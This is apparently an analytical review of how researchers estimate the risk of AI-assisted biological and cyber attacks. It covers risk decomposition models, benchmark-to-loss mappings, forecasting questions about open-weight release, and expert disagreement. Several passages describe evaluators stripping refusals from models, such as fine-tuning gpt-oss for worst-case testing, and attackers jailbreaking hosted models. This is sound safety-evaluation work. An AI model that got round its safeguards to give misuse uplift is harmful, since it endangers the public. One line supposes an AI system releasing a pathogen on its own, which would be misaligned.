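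His simulations also show how strongly the factors interact. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of graduates who would try rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. So the risk depends heavily on whether AI that makes an attack easier also makes more people want to attempt one, and the evidence on that factor is among the weakest.

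### Why the deaths do not multiply out

Righetti lists 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic that takes hold. Multiplying this by the annual probabilities gives 3,750 and about 26,000 deaths a year, almost twice the published 2,000 and 14,000. A likely reason is that the 2.5 million is a mean, as he describes it, while the published totals are medians. His range for the number of deaths is 100,000 to 10 million, and he mostly uses lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale). A lognormal distribution with that range has a mean of about 2.7 million but a median of 1 million. Using the median gives 1,500 and 10,500 deaths a year, somewhat nearer to the published totals. The difference between mean and median may also explain why his tables put the share who overcome the other obstacles at 33% in one place and 26% in another. A lognormal distribution with his range of 10% to 70%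 has a mean of about 32% and a median of 26%.

Policymakers need the mean for a cost-benefit analysis, and "expected deaths" normally refers to the mean. If the simulated totals are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per life. At the same value per life, the increase in the mean would come to more than $400 billion. This difference matters when a developer compares the risk with its threshold for severe harm.

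The mean also depends on how likely the worst epidemics are. Most of the sources that Righetti compared imply a mean of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the means fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### What the reviewers thought

The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model spent about five hours each on it in March and April 2025. They gave a low and a high value for every factor, saw what these implied for the total, and then gave a final estimate that could differ from it. After reading a summary of the group's answers they could revise their own. If AI passed the tests, their median for the annual probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and for expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. (Righetti uses these lower probabilities as the headline on GovAI's summary page, so readers may meet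 either pair.)

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft that explained his figures and may have anchored on them. Participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues made their forecasts without seeing his estimates, but he used their answers as inputs for several factors, which partly explains any similarity between the survey and the final result.

The reviewers' answers are more informative about where people disagree. The median expert thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti expected 981,000. This difference explains much of why the experts expected a smaller rise in risk. The median superforecaster's estimate of how likely science graduates were to try was about three times Righetti's. For some factors, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

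Uncertainty also grew along the chain. The top of the median reviewer's range was about ten times the bottom for the number of people, a hundred times for the probability of an epidemic and a thousand times for deaths. Better statistics on the number of graduates would therefore hardly narrow the final range. Laboratory trials could help with the second factor. Righetti notes that national security agencies may have private information about how many people try.

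### From benchmark scores to ransomware losses

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, and their results apply to the AI models the participants used. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI models, are cheap to rerun whenever a developer releases a new model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to translate benchmark scores directly into risk. They modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and measured the harm in dollars lost per year.

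For each kind of attack, they first used police, government and industry data to estimate the losses without useful help from AI, and an expert reviewed each risk model. They then asked how the estimate would change if attackers had full access to an AI model with certain abilities, either by defeating a hosted model's safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. They split the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use.

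Two benchmarks represented the abilities. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. For each factor, such as the number of attackers or the chance of getting into a company's network, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. They estimated what the factor would be if a given task were the hardest one an AI model could do. The researchers can join up these estimates to get a risk estimate for any benchmark score.

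This takes a lot of work. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors with five tasks each, and wrote reasons for each one. The IDEA protocol required them to give every estimate twice. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists whom the researchers invited agreed to take part, and this small convenience sample estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the researchers used AI models as the experts.

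The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%, whereas an expert can imagine twice as many attackers or a hundred times as many. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder, so the experts disagreed most about the effects of more capable models, which policymakers most want to know about.

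The simulated total for the ransomware scenario was very skewed. More than three-quarters of the results were below the mean, so the mean alone would overstate the typical result.

Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, as if the AI model's capability made no difference. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their peers disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. This suggests that some experts allowed much more than others for the possibility that they were wrong, though it doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

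Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI models of autumn 2025 increased losses in seven of the nine scenarios. They found no single factor that explained most of the increase in every case. AI models supplied the estimates for eight of the scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of what human experts believe.

Linking benchmark scores to attacks also requires judgement. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which many attacks rely on, and Murray and colleagues note that no data connect benchmark scores to the success of real attackers. The 50 estimates break one large guess about risk into many smaller guesses about how a model that can solve the benchmark puzzles could help a criminal.

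### Small errors, linked steps and missing routes

Breaking a question into smaller ones helps experts apply what they know, but multiplying their answers can magnify the errors. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with a true chance of 50%, so 3.1% of attacks succeed. If experts say 60% for every step, the product is 7.8%, two and a half times too high, although each answer is off by only ten percentage points. If they say 40%, the product is 1.0%. If they are ten points too high on two steps, ten points too low on two others and right about the fifth, the product is 2.9%, close to the true figure. Random errors therefore tend to cancel out, but the error from a shared tendency to overrate or underrate AI grows with each step.

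Treating linked steps as independent can cause a larger error. Suppose half of the attackers in the example are skilled and have a 90% chance at each step, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average is still 50% per step, but nearly 30% of attacks now succeed, because a skilled attacker who passes one step will probably pass the others. Multiplying the averages gives about a tenth of the right answer. Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the example, the correct answers are 50% for the first step but 82% for the second, since most of the attackers who get that far are skilled. The method works only if the experts make this adjustment in their heads. Righetti deals with part of the problem by estimating his three groups separately.

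Other links are harder to model. More people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues do not model this link, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Righetti includes it by assuming that the number of people who try doubles, and that assumption accounts for nearly half of the rise in the calculation above.

A risk model also leaves out every route to harm that its builder did not think of. The usual remedy is to add a "leak" term for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Righetti says his result is better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI models, since states and larger groups might also use them. Other omissions bias estimates upward. The cyber risk models, for example, leave out improvements in defence that would reduce the estimated losses.

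Splitting a risk into finer steps does not solve these problems. Murray and colleagues point out that experts who estimate a broad step can allow for routes that nobody has listed, whereas with narrow steps each expert may picture a different kind of attack. Multiplying their estimates may then give a probability that doesn't correspond to any attack they had in mind. Including an unnecessary step also lowers the overall estimate, by a fifth if the step has an 80% chance of success, so Murray and colleagues try to include only steps the attack needs.

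Reviewers can catch some errors. Murray and colleagues replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a cyber model, and the reasons given for them, with false ones, and the expert who reviewed the model objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, and cyber experts have many past attacks to compare estimates against, while nobody has comparable experience of epidemics caused by lone attackers.

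Because of these weaknesses, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, though they think the models can help to compare risks and set priorities. Ratios are more reliable than totals because an error that affects both sides of a comparison by the same factor cancels out. If people in the lone-attacker model were ten times less likely to try than Righetti assumed, both before and after AI passed the tests, the risk would still rise sevenfold. But the estimate of additional deaths would fall from 12,000 a year to 1,200, and a government needs that number to weigh the downsides of restricting AI models against the lives it might save.

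## Do the forecasts show what open release itself adds?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much open release would change the probability of the harm over a given period. If the probability is 0.5% with release and 0.4% without it, release adds 0.1 percentage points. The other 0.4% would exist anyway because of laboratory accidents, attackers who use no AI, and other models.

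The probability without release is harder to estimate because "not releasing" can mean keeping the model inside the company, offering it as a hosted service or publishing the weights a year later, and each alternative gives a different answer. Other developers also keep publishing weights whatever this one decides, so the right comparison is with the future without this release, which may differ a good deal from today. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that estimates of marginal risk need a shared baseline of this kind, which is often difficult to agree on.

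Open release can even reduce harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists as a benefit of open weights that defenders can adapt models and run them on their own systems. In cybersecurity, a release might therefore prevent more attacks than it enables. A release can also add risk through other models, because attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

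Most published forecasts estimate what AI capability adds to the risk, not what open release adds. The 2025 panel's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the condition that a model matched the best virologists, whether or not anybody could download it. The model that met this condition, o3, was hosted. In the later survey, Parry and colleagues asked participants to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices with AI models completed the laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of those with only the internet. The median forecast of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The organisers of the original trial had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models, so the novices had the kind of access that an open-weight model gives, but a person who jailbreaks a hosted model also has that access.

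Righetti likewise assumes that models pass two tests and that nobody adds safeguards. The cyber models that Murray, Quarks and colleagues built do not distinguish between a hosted model with defeated safeguards and a modified open-weight one. The published figures from these studies therefore don't show how much of the added risk comes from open weights. The share could be anywhere from almost none, if any attacker could get round a hosted model's safeguards, to nearly all, if hosted models were perfectly secure.

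### Three safeguards in one answer

The safeguards scenario in Williams and colleagues' study came closest to asking about open release, but it combined closed weights, jailbreak protection and order screening, so the median's fall from 1.25% to 0.4% reflects all three. The table shows how two hypothetical experts could agree on both published figures and disagree completely about the effect of closed weights.

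| Measures in force, if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | Expert F | Expert G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Order screening | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Order screening and jailbreak protection, with open weights still legal | 0.45% | 1.1% |
| All three | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Expert F thinks closed weights remove 0.05 percentage points once the other measures are in place, while Expert G thinks they remove 0.7. A government deciding whether to ban open release of the most capable models would need the answers in the third row.

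Asking about each measure separately would not solve the problem, because the effects of closed weights and jailbreak protection depend on each other. Protecting a hosted model against jailbreaks achieves little if people can download an equally capable model and remove its refusals, and closing the weights achieves little if anyone can jailbreak the hosted version. Either measure might have almost no effect alone but a large effect when combined with the other, so no fixed share of the 0.85-point fall is due to closed weights. The organisers would have to ask about all eight combinations of the three measures. If they had less time, they could ask about all three measures together, the same package without closed weights, and closed weights alone.

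Participants also had to assume that AI had already enabled half of non-experts to synthesise the virus, but it was unclear whether the model was open-weight or hosted. A later rule requiring closed weights could still stop the ability from spreading if the model was hosted, but would come too late if it was open-weight. Two participants with identical views about biology and policy might therefore have given different answers because they pictured different kinds of model.

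### Conditional forecasts and causal ones

Asking separate questions would still have produced conditional forecasts, and a government needs causal ones. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome in futures where the condition comes true for any reason, while a causal forecast gives the probability if somebody makes the condition true and changes nothing else. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example from American elections. A good forecaster might say that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and might then continue. That forecast gives no reason to think that voting for them harms the economy.

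A rule requiring closed weights raises the same difficulty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If one of them does, an incident such as an alarming test result or a failed attack will probably have prompted it. The next table describes an invented forecaster who gives such an incident a one-in-five chance.

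| | Chance of this future | Chance that governments require closed weights | Annual risk without the rule | Annual risk with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarming incident | 80% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Alarming incident | 20% | 70% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

This forecaster believes that the rule cuts the risk by a third, whether or not there has been an incident. But if governments have imposed the rule, there has probably been an incident (a 64% chance), so the forecast is higher with the rule (0.7%) than without it (0.4%). Anyone who compared the two forecasts would conclude that closed weights make epidemics more likely.

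The forecasts can also overstate the benefit of closed weights. Governments that require closed weights may be cautious in general, and may also pay for better disease surveillance or stricter laboratory inspections. A forecaster who expects this will assign a low probability to harm under the rule, partly because of those other measures.

According to Astral Codex Ten, a causal forecast is in effect a combination of conditional ones. The organisers ask for the risk with and without the rule, both if an incident happens and if it doesn't, then weight the answers by the chance of an incident, which stays at 20% whatever governments do. The invented forecaster's estimate of the risk is then 0.54% without the rule and 0.36% with it, a reduction of 0.18 percentage points. With ten yes-or-no variables, the organisers would have to ask about 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, though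 an AI forecaster could work through them.

Testing whether anyone forecasts causal effects well is harder still, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying this with AI forecasters in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload from a saved position, change in one respect and play again. Forecasting a game is much easier than forecasting a biological attack, so these experiments can at most show whether forecasters who do well on conditional questions also do well on causal ones.

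### What a four-month head start adds

The baseline for a release decision changes whenever another developer publishes a comparable model. Zhang reports that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, once estimated that open-weight models were six months to a year behind closed ones. Its estimate for May 2026 was four months.

Test results on dangerous subjects are less uniform. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on cyber and biology tasks and put it a few months behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, found that Moonshot AI's model, released in July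 2026, performed significantly below the newest closed models. So a single figure for the lag is only a rough guide to any one ability.

Four months is still a useful figure for a worked example. Suppose the annual risk of a large epidemic is 0.3% while no open-weight model has a certain ability and 1.5% once one does (the 2025 panel's medians, used here only for illustration). The developer of the most capable closed model publishes its weights, four months before an equally capable open-weight model would otherwise have appeared. The release adds 1.2 percentage points of annual risk for a third of a year, or 0.4 percentage points in total, because the annual risk would have risen to 1.5% after four months anyway.

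The result depends almost entirely on how long the next developer would have taken.

| When an equally capable open-weight model would otherwise appear | Total risk that the release adds |
|---|---|
| It already exists | about none |
| One month later | 0.1 percentage points |
| Four months later | 0.4 percentage points |
| One year later | 1.2 percentage points |
| Five years later | 5.8 percentage points |

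A total of 0.4 percentage points is small compared with the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, but it would amount to 10,000 expected deaths if the epidemic killed 2.5 million people, the average in Righetti's model.

The release adds less risk if people can already jailbreak the hosted version. If the annual risk is already 0.9% for that reason, the release adds 0.6 percentage points a year, or 0.2 points over the four-month lead. But developers build on one another's open models, so a release may also bring forward the next ones. It would then add more risk, because each later stage would also come four months early.

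The four-month lag also applies only to a developer at the closed frontier. If a developer's model is only the best of the open-weight models, releasing it makes an ability openly available sooner by however long the next open-weight model takes to match it, which may be weeks.

A series of releases can have a large effect even if each release has a small one. Suppose the annual risk is 0.3%, and twelve developers in turn release models that each raise it by 0.1 percentage points compared with the best earlier open-weight model. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they have raised the annual risk to 1.5%. An assessor who compared every model with the open-weight models available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, would see the whole rise.

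If two developers are about to publish equally capable models, each can say that its own release adds nothing because the other's will come anyway. But if both held back, the ability might arrive a year later, so the two releases together add 1.2 points. The individual figure is right for a developer that cannot influence its rival, but a government that can restrain both needs the joint figure.

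### What tests of open-weight models show

Tests of the models themselves can establish part of the baseline by showing whether a release would give the public an ability that no open-weight model already provides. OpenAI ran such tests before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that testing the release version, which refuses dangerous requests, shows little about what a determined attacker could do with it. They therefore trained a copy to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars might.

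On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It usually scored higher than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but its lead was clear only on a troubleshooting test. On four further tests by SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, and that its marginal risk was minimal. They report that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

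OpenAI's study is better evidence about open release than any of the forecasts because it compares the company's model with what people could already download. It probably overstates the gap, since Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open-weight models no comparable extra training. On the other hand, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the comparison covers a single date, so it doesn't show how soon a rival would have caught up.

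The tests also measure only capability, not risk. One of SecureBio's four was the VCT, on which o3 had matched the best virologists by April 2025, so an open-weight model may have come close to the panel's 1.5% condition about four months after a closed one met it. An average over four tests can't show that it met the condition. A lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek could matter a great deal if risk jumps when a model passes that threshold, but it matters little if risk rises smoothly with capability. Deciding which is more likely takes expert judgement, and Wallace and colleagues did not ask a panel.

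The open-weight models in RAND's 2026 study had safeguards that were easy to remove and were already nearly as capable as the most advanced closed models, so another open release at the same level should add little risk. But the finding also suggests that earlier releases may have added a good deal of risk, which a comparison with the newest open-weight models would miss. Guerra, who led the study, notes that closed models are not tamper-proof either, so keeping a model closed leaves some of the risk.

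How much risk open release adds depends on the safeguards of the hosted model it is compared with. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. A forecast based only on capability would give the two models nearly the same risk. According to The Next Web, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

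Few developers publish evidence of this kind. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose four ways of evaluating open-weight models in proportion to their risks. They reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one met all four proposals and most met none. For most releases, a panel would have to guess the model's worst-case abilities as well as the consequences of those abilities.

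### A question about open release

A better forecasting question would fix the model, the alternative to release and the tools already available. It would also prevent participants from drawing conclusions from the fact that the release took place. A coin toss can do this, even an imaginary one:

> On 1 January 2027 a developer offers a hosted model that matches the best virology team on the VCT if somebody removes its refusals. No open-weight model can do this yet. The developer tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the developer publishes the weights that day. If it lands tails, the developer keeps the model hosted, with its present safeguards, until at least 1 January 2029. (a) If the coin lands heads, what is the probability that a deliberate attack during 2027 or 2028 starts an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people within twelve months, as judged by a panel named today? (b) What is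 the probability if it lands tails? (c) If it lands tails, when will another developer publish the weights of an equally capable model?

A coin toss is unrelated to how worried governments are or how fast AI is advancing, so any difference between (a) and (b) must come from the release. The answers to (c) help explain disagreements. An expert who expects a rival model within a month should see little difference between heads and tails, while one who expects none for two years might see a large one. The question leaves out accidents because most would happen regardless of the release, and including them would make a small difference harder to see in the larger total.

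The analyst should subtract (b) from (a) for each participant and then combine the differences, because a single participant can create a gap between two medians, as in the invented panel of five above.

The organisers could also ask separately about different attackers. Zhang proposes describing them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state programme, which suggests that losing the safeguards matters most for lone attackers. However, Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which few lone attackers have. The added risk might therefore come mainly from small groups with some money and skill, and the answers to a single question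 about "an attack" would not show this.

No outcome could settle the coin question, since the developer can take only one branch and an epidemic is unlikely on either. A laboratory trial could answer the narrower question of how much publishing the weights adds to novices' performance. Novices would attempt harmless tasks in three groups, all with web access and the best existing open-weight models. The first group would have nothing more, the second would also have the new model as a hosted service with its safeguards, and the third would have the new model without them. The gap between the second and third groups would show how much the safeguards hold people back, and the gap between the first and third would show what publishing the weights adds. Forecasters could predict both gaps before the trial and revise their answers to (a) and (b) afterwards.

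In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a way to choose such companion questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to write 75 questions whose answers would substantially change participants' views on AI risk, and estimated how much information each would provide about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. If the method were applied to open release, a virologist who thinks laboratory skill is the main barrier might choose the trial. Someone who thinks few people want to start an epidemic would learn little from the trial, and might instead ask how often the police find modified open-weight models in the possession of people planning attacks.

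## Why do groups of experts disagree?

Domain experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about epidemics on the 2025 panel, but two such groups had disagreed widely in an earlier tournament. In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on biological, nuclear, AI and other risks forecast threats to humanity in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, a hundred times the median superforecaster's 0.01%.

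### The 2022 tournament

Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and finally joined mixed teams in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. The median forecasts in the table come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* For the questions about 1% and 10% of the population dying, the deaths had to occur within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

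| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
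| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the probability of a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and their estimates for an engineered one differed less than fourfold. Taken at face value, the medians imply that the experts expected one in three engineered pandemics of that size to kill almost everyone, while the superforecasters expected about one in eighty. Most of the hundredfold gap between the groups therefore comes from disagreement about whether such a pandemic would kill almost everyone. A government that already wants to prevent a million deaths has less reason to care about this gap than its size suggests.

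The experts' 1% also comes from very few people. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the survey before the tournament and seven answered the one after it, so the median is one person's answer, the fourth of seven. Karger, the lead author of the paper on the tournament, warns in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

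Debate did not close the gap. The teams debated the questions about 1% of humanity dying, and the experts' final forecasts were still more than twice the superforecasters'. The organisers asked the 10% and extinction questions only in the two surveys, because they feared that written arguments about them might give somebody dangerous ideas. Between the surveys, the superforecasters lowered their forecast of extinction from an engineered pathogen about tenfold while the experts raised theirs slightly, so the gap grew from roughly tenfold to a hundredfold. Williams found the same pattern among the people who answered both surveys, so the experts who dropped out did not cause it. Both groups lowered their forecasts of extinction from natural pathogens about tenfold.

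Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will soon show they were wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts over long periods but not over short ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This counts against the worried side, but a superforecaster's long-range forecast of 0.01% can't be checked soon either.

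Some of the experts' forecasts are hard to reconcile. They expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the superforecasters expected 2. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the median expert expected none, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.038 for attacks by groups or individuals and 0.15 for attacks by states. So the experts thought extinction a hundred times more likely but expected fewer of these larger attacks. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes, or that they had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. Some experts may also have expected the danger to arrive after 2050, and others may have given the most likely number of attacks, which is zero even for someone who thinks a large attack has a one-in-five chance.

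### The 2026 panel

Superforecasters sometimes rate harm from AI as more likely than experts do. The institute now surveys a standing group of AI experts every month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked all three groups how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

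The eight-point gap between experts and superforecasters could be chance, but these answers don't suggest that superforecasters are less worried. The threshold probably explains why. Participants most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and people deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower. Infrastructure already fails and hackers already attack it, so a forecaster who reasons from past frequencies and one who reasons from what AI can do may arrive at similar numbers. In 2022 the two groups were also closest on natural pandemics, which have a long record, and furthest apart on human extinction, which has never happened.

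The median expert on the same panel gave a 1% chance if AI progresses slowly, and 5% if it progresses rapidly, that by 2050 an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel's forecast for a disaster with 50 deaths was 12 to 60 times higher than for one with 800 million, a far larger gap than the one between its experts and the superforecasters.

The medians also don't show disagreement within the expert group. In earlier forecasts by the panel's 339 members, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

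### Thresholds, periods and scales

A study led by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland also produced high estimates, over only five years. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. The specialists' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" by 2030 was 21%. The next table compares this estimate with other expert forecasts.

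| Event | Threshold | Period | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic (2025 biosecurity panel) | 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 0.3% |
| Engineered pathogen (2022 tournament) | 10% of humanity | to 2100 | 3% |
| AI-driven event (2026 panel) | 50 deaths or $100 billion | to 2050 | 62% |
| AI-related catastrophe with slow or rapid progress (2026 panel) | 10% of humanity | to 2030 | 0.08% or 1% |
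| AI used for weapons or cyberattacks (Saeri and colleagues) | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent | to 2030 | 21% |

The order of two forecasts can reverse when they are converted to the same period. The biosecurity panel's 0.3% in the first row is an annual risk, which would add up to about 20% if it stayed constant from 2028 to 2100. The panel's answer therefore implies a higher risk over the century than the tournament experts' 3% in the second row. This is to be expected, because it takes far fewer deaths to meet the panel's threshold.

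The 21% and the 62% are also closer than they look. The 2026 panel's experts gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% by 2031, close to 21% by 2030. The two questions set very different thresholds for deaths but the same threshold for financial damage, and a cyberattack might cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues counted harm in ten areas, including damage to democracy and privacy, and MIT FutureTech told participants to use the highest level of severity where several kinds of harm were possible. A costly cyberattack therefore counts as much as an epidemic that kills a million people, and readers can't tell how much of the 21% concerns biological harm.

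The format of the answers may have raised the figure too. Each participant divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so somebody with no opinion who spread the points evenly would have put 20 on catastrophe. The published figure is an average, not a median, so a minority of very high answers could also have raised it. Participants also had to assume that nobody would take additional measures against AI risks. When they instead assumed pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues did not define those measures and acknowledge that participants may have pictured different ones.

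Saeri and colleagues are careful to describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and they point out that tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their argument that a 10% risk would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks is harder to defend, because those frameworks require the percentage to be a real estimate of how often the harm occurs.

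### Whether laboratory skill still protects the public

Experts forecasting the same event can still disagree about how hard it would be to bring about. Much of that dispute is about tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from laboratory work and cannot easily write down. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who did complicated chemistry to make an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

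If Brent and McKelvey are right, keeping the weights of newer models private comes too late to stop the first dangerous step, since anyone can already download Llama. But their evidence supports a narrower claim. The extremist is one success, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. He also worked with chemicals, which do not have to be kept alive. Brent and McKelvey judged the models' instructions without testing whether people could follow them at the bench, which is the point in dispute.

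*To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, by Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, reports the views of people with decades of laboratory experience. They think biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term. They accept that models make some steps easier and cheaper, such as understanding published research, and that robots and automated laboratories could one day reduce the skill required.

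Practitioners also disagree with each other. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could misuse the published genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey, who also works at RAND, began with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students. He removed those without the technique, the equipment or the ability to work out the method, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000, or up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including staff in industry, and ended with 40 to 70.

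The experts differed mainly over how hard the final laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night for months. Only the first is a matter of skill. Montague assumed that one person in ten has the knowledge for it, one laboratory in ten has the equipment, and one person in a hundred has long, unsupervised access. The assumption about access reduces his total as much as the other two combined. A chatbot that made everyone competent would multiply his estimate by ten, to a total still below a thousand people. Laboratory trials can test the assumption about skill, and forecasts moved closer together after one such trial, but trials of novices can't measure how well universities supervise their staff.

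### Past attacks or possible ones

The other main dispute is about where a forecast should start. Some experts start with how often biological attacks have happened and ask what might have changed. Others start with what an attacker would need and ask which obstacles AI removes.

People who start from the historical record can point to how rare fatal bioterrorist attacks have been. Olvera counts one since the 1980s, the American anthrax letters of 2001. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the letters killed five people, and that the United States produces nearly 10,000 new doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use them. Olvera's interviewees add that viruses make poor weapons because an attacker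 can't aim or time them. AI also helps people plan bombings and cyberattacks, so it may not make pathogens more attractive by comparison.

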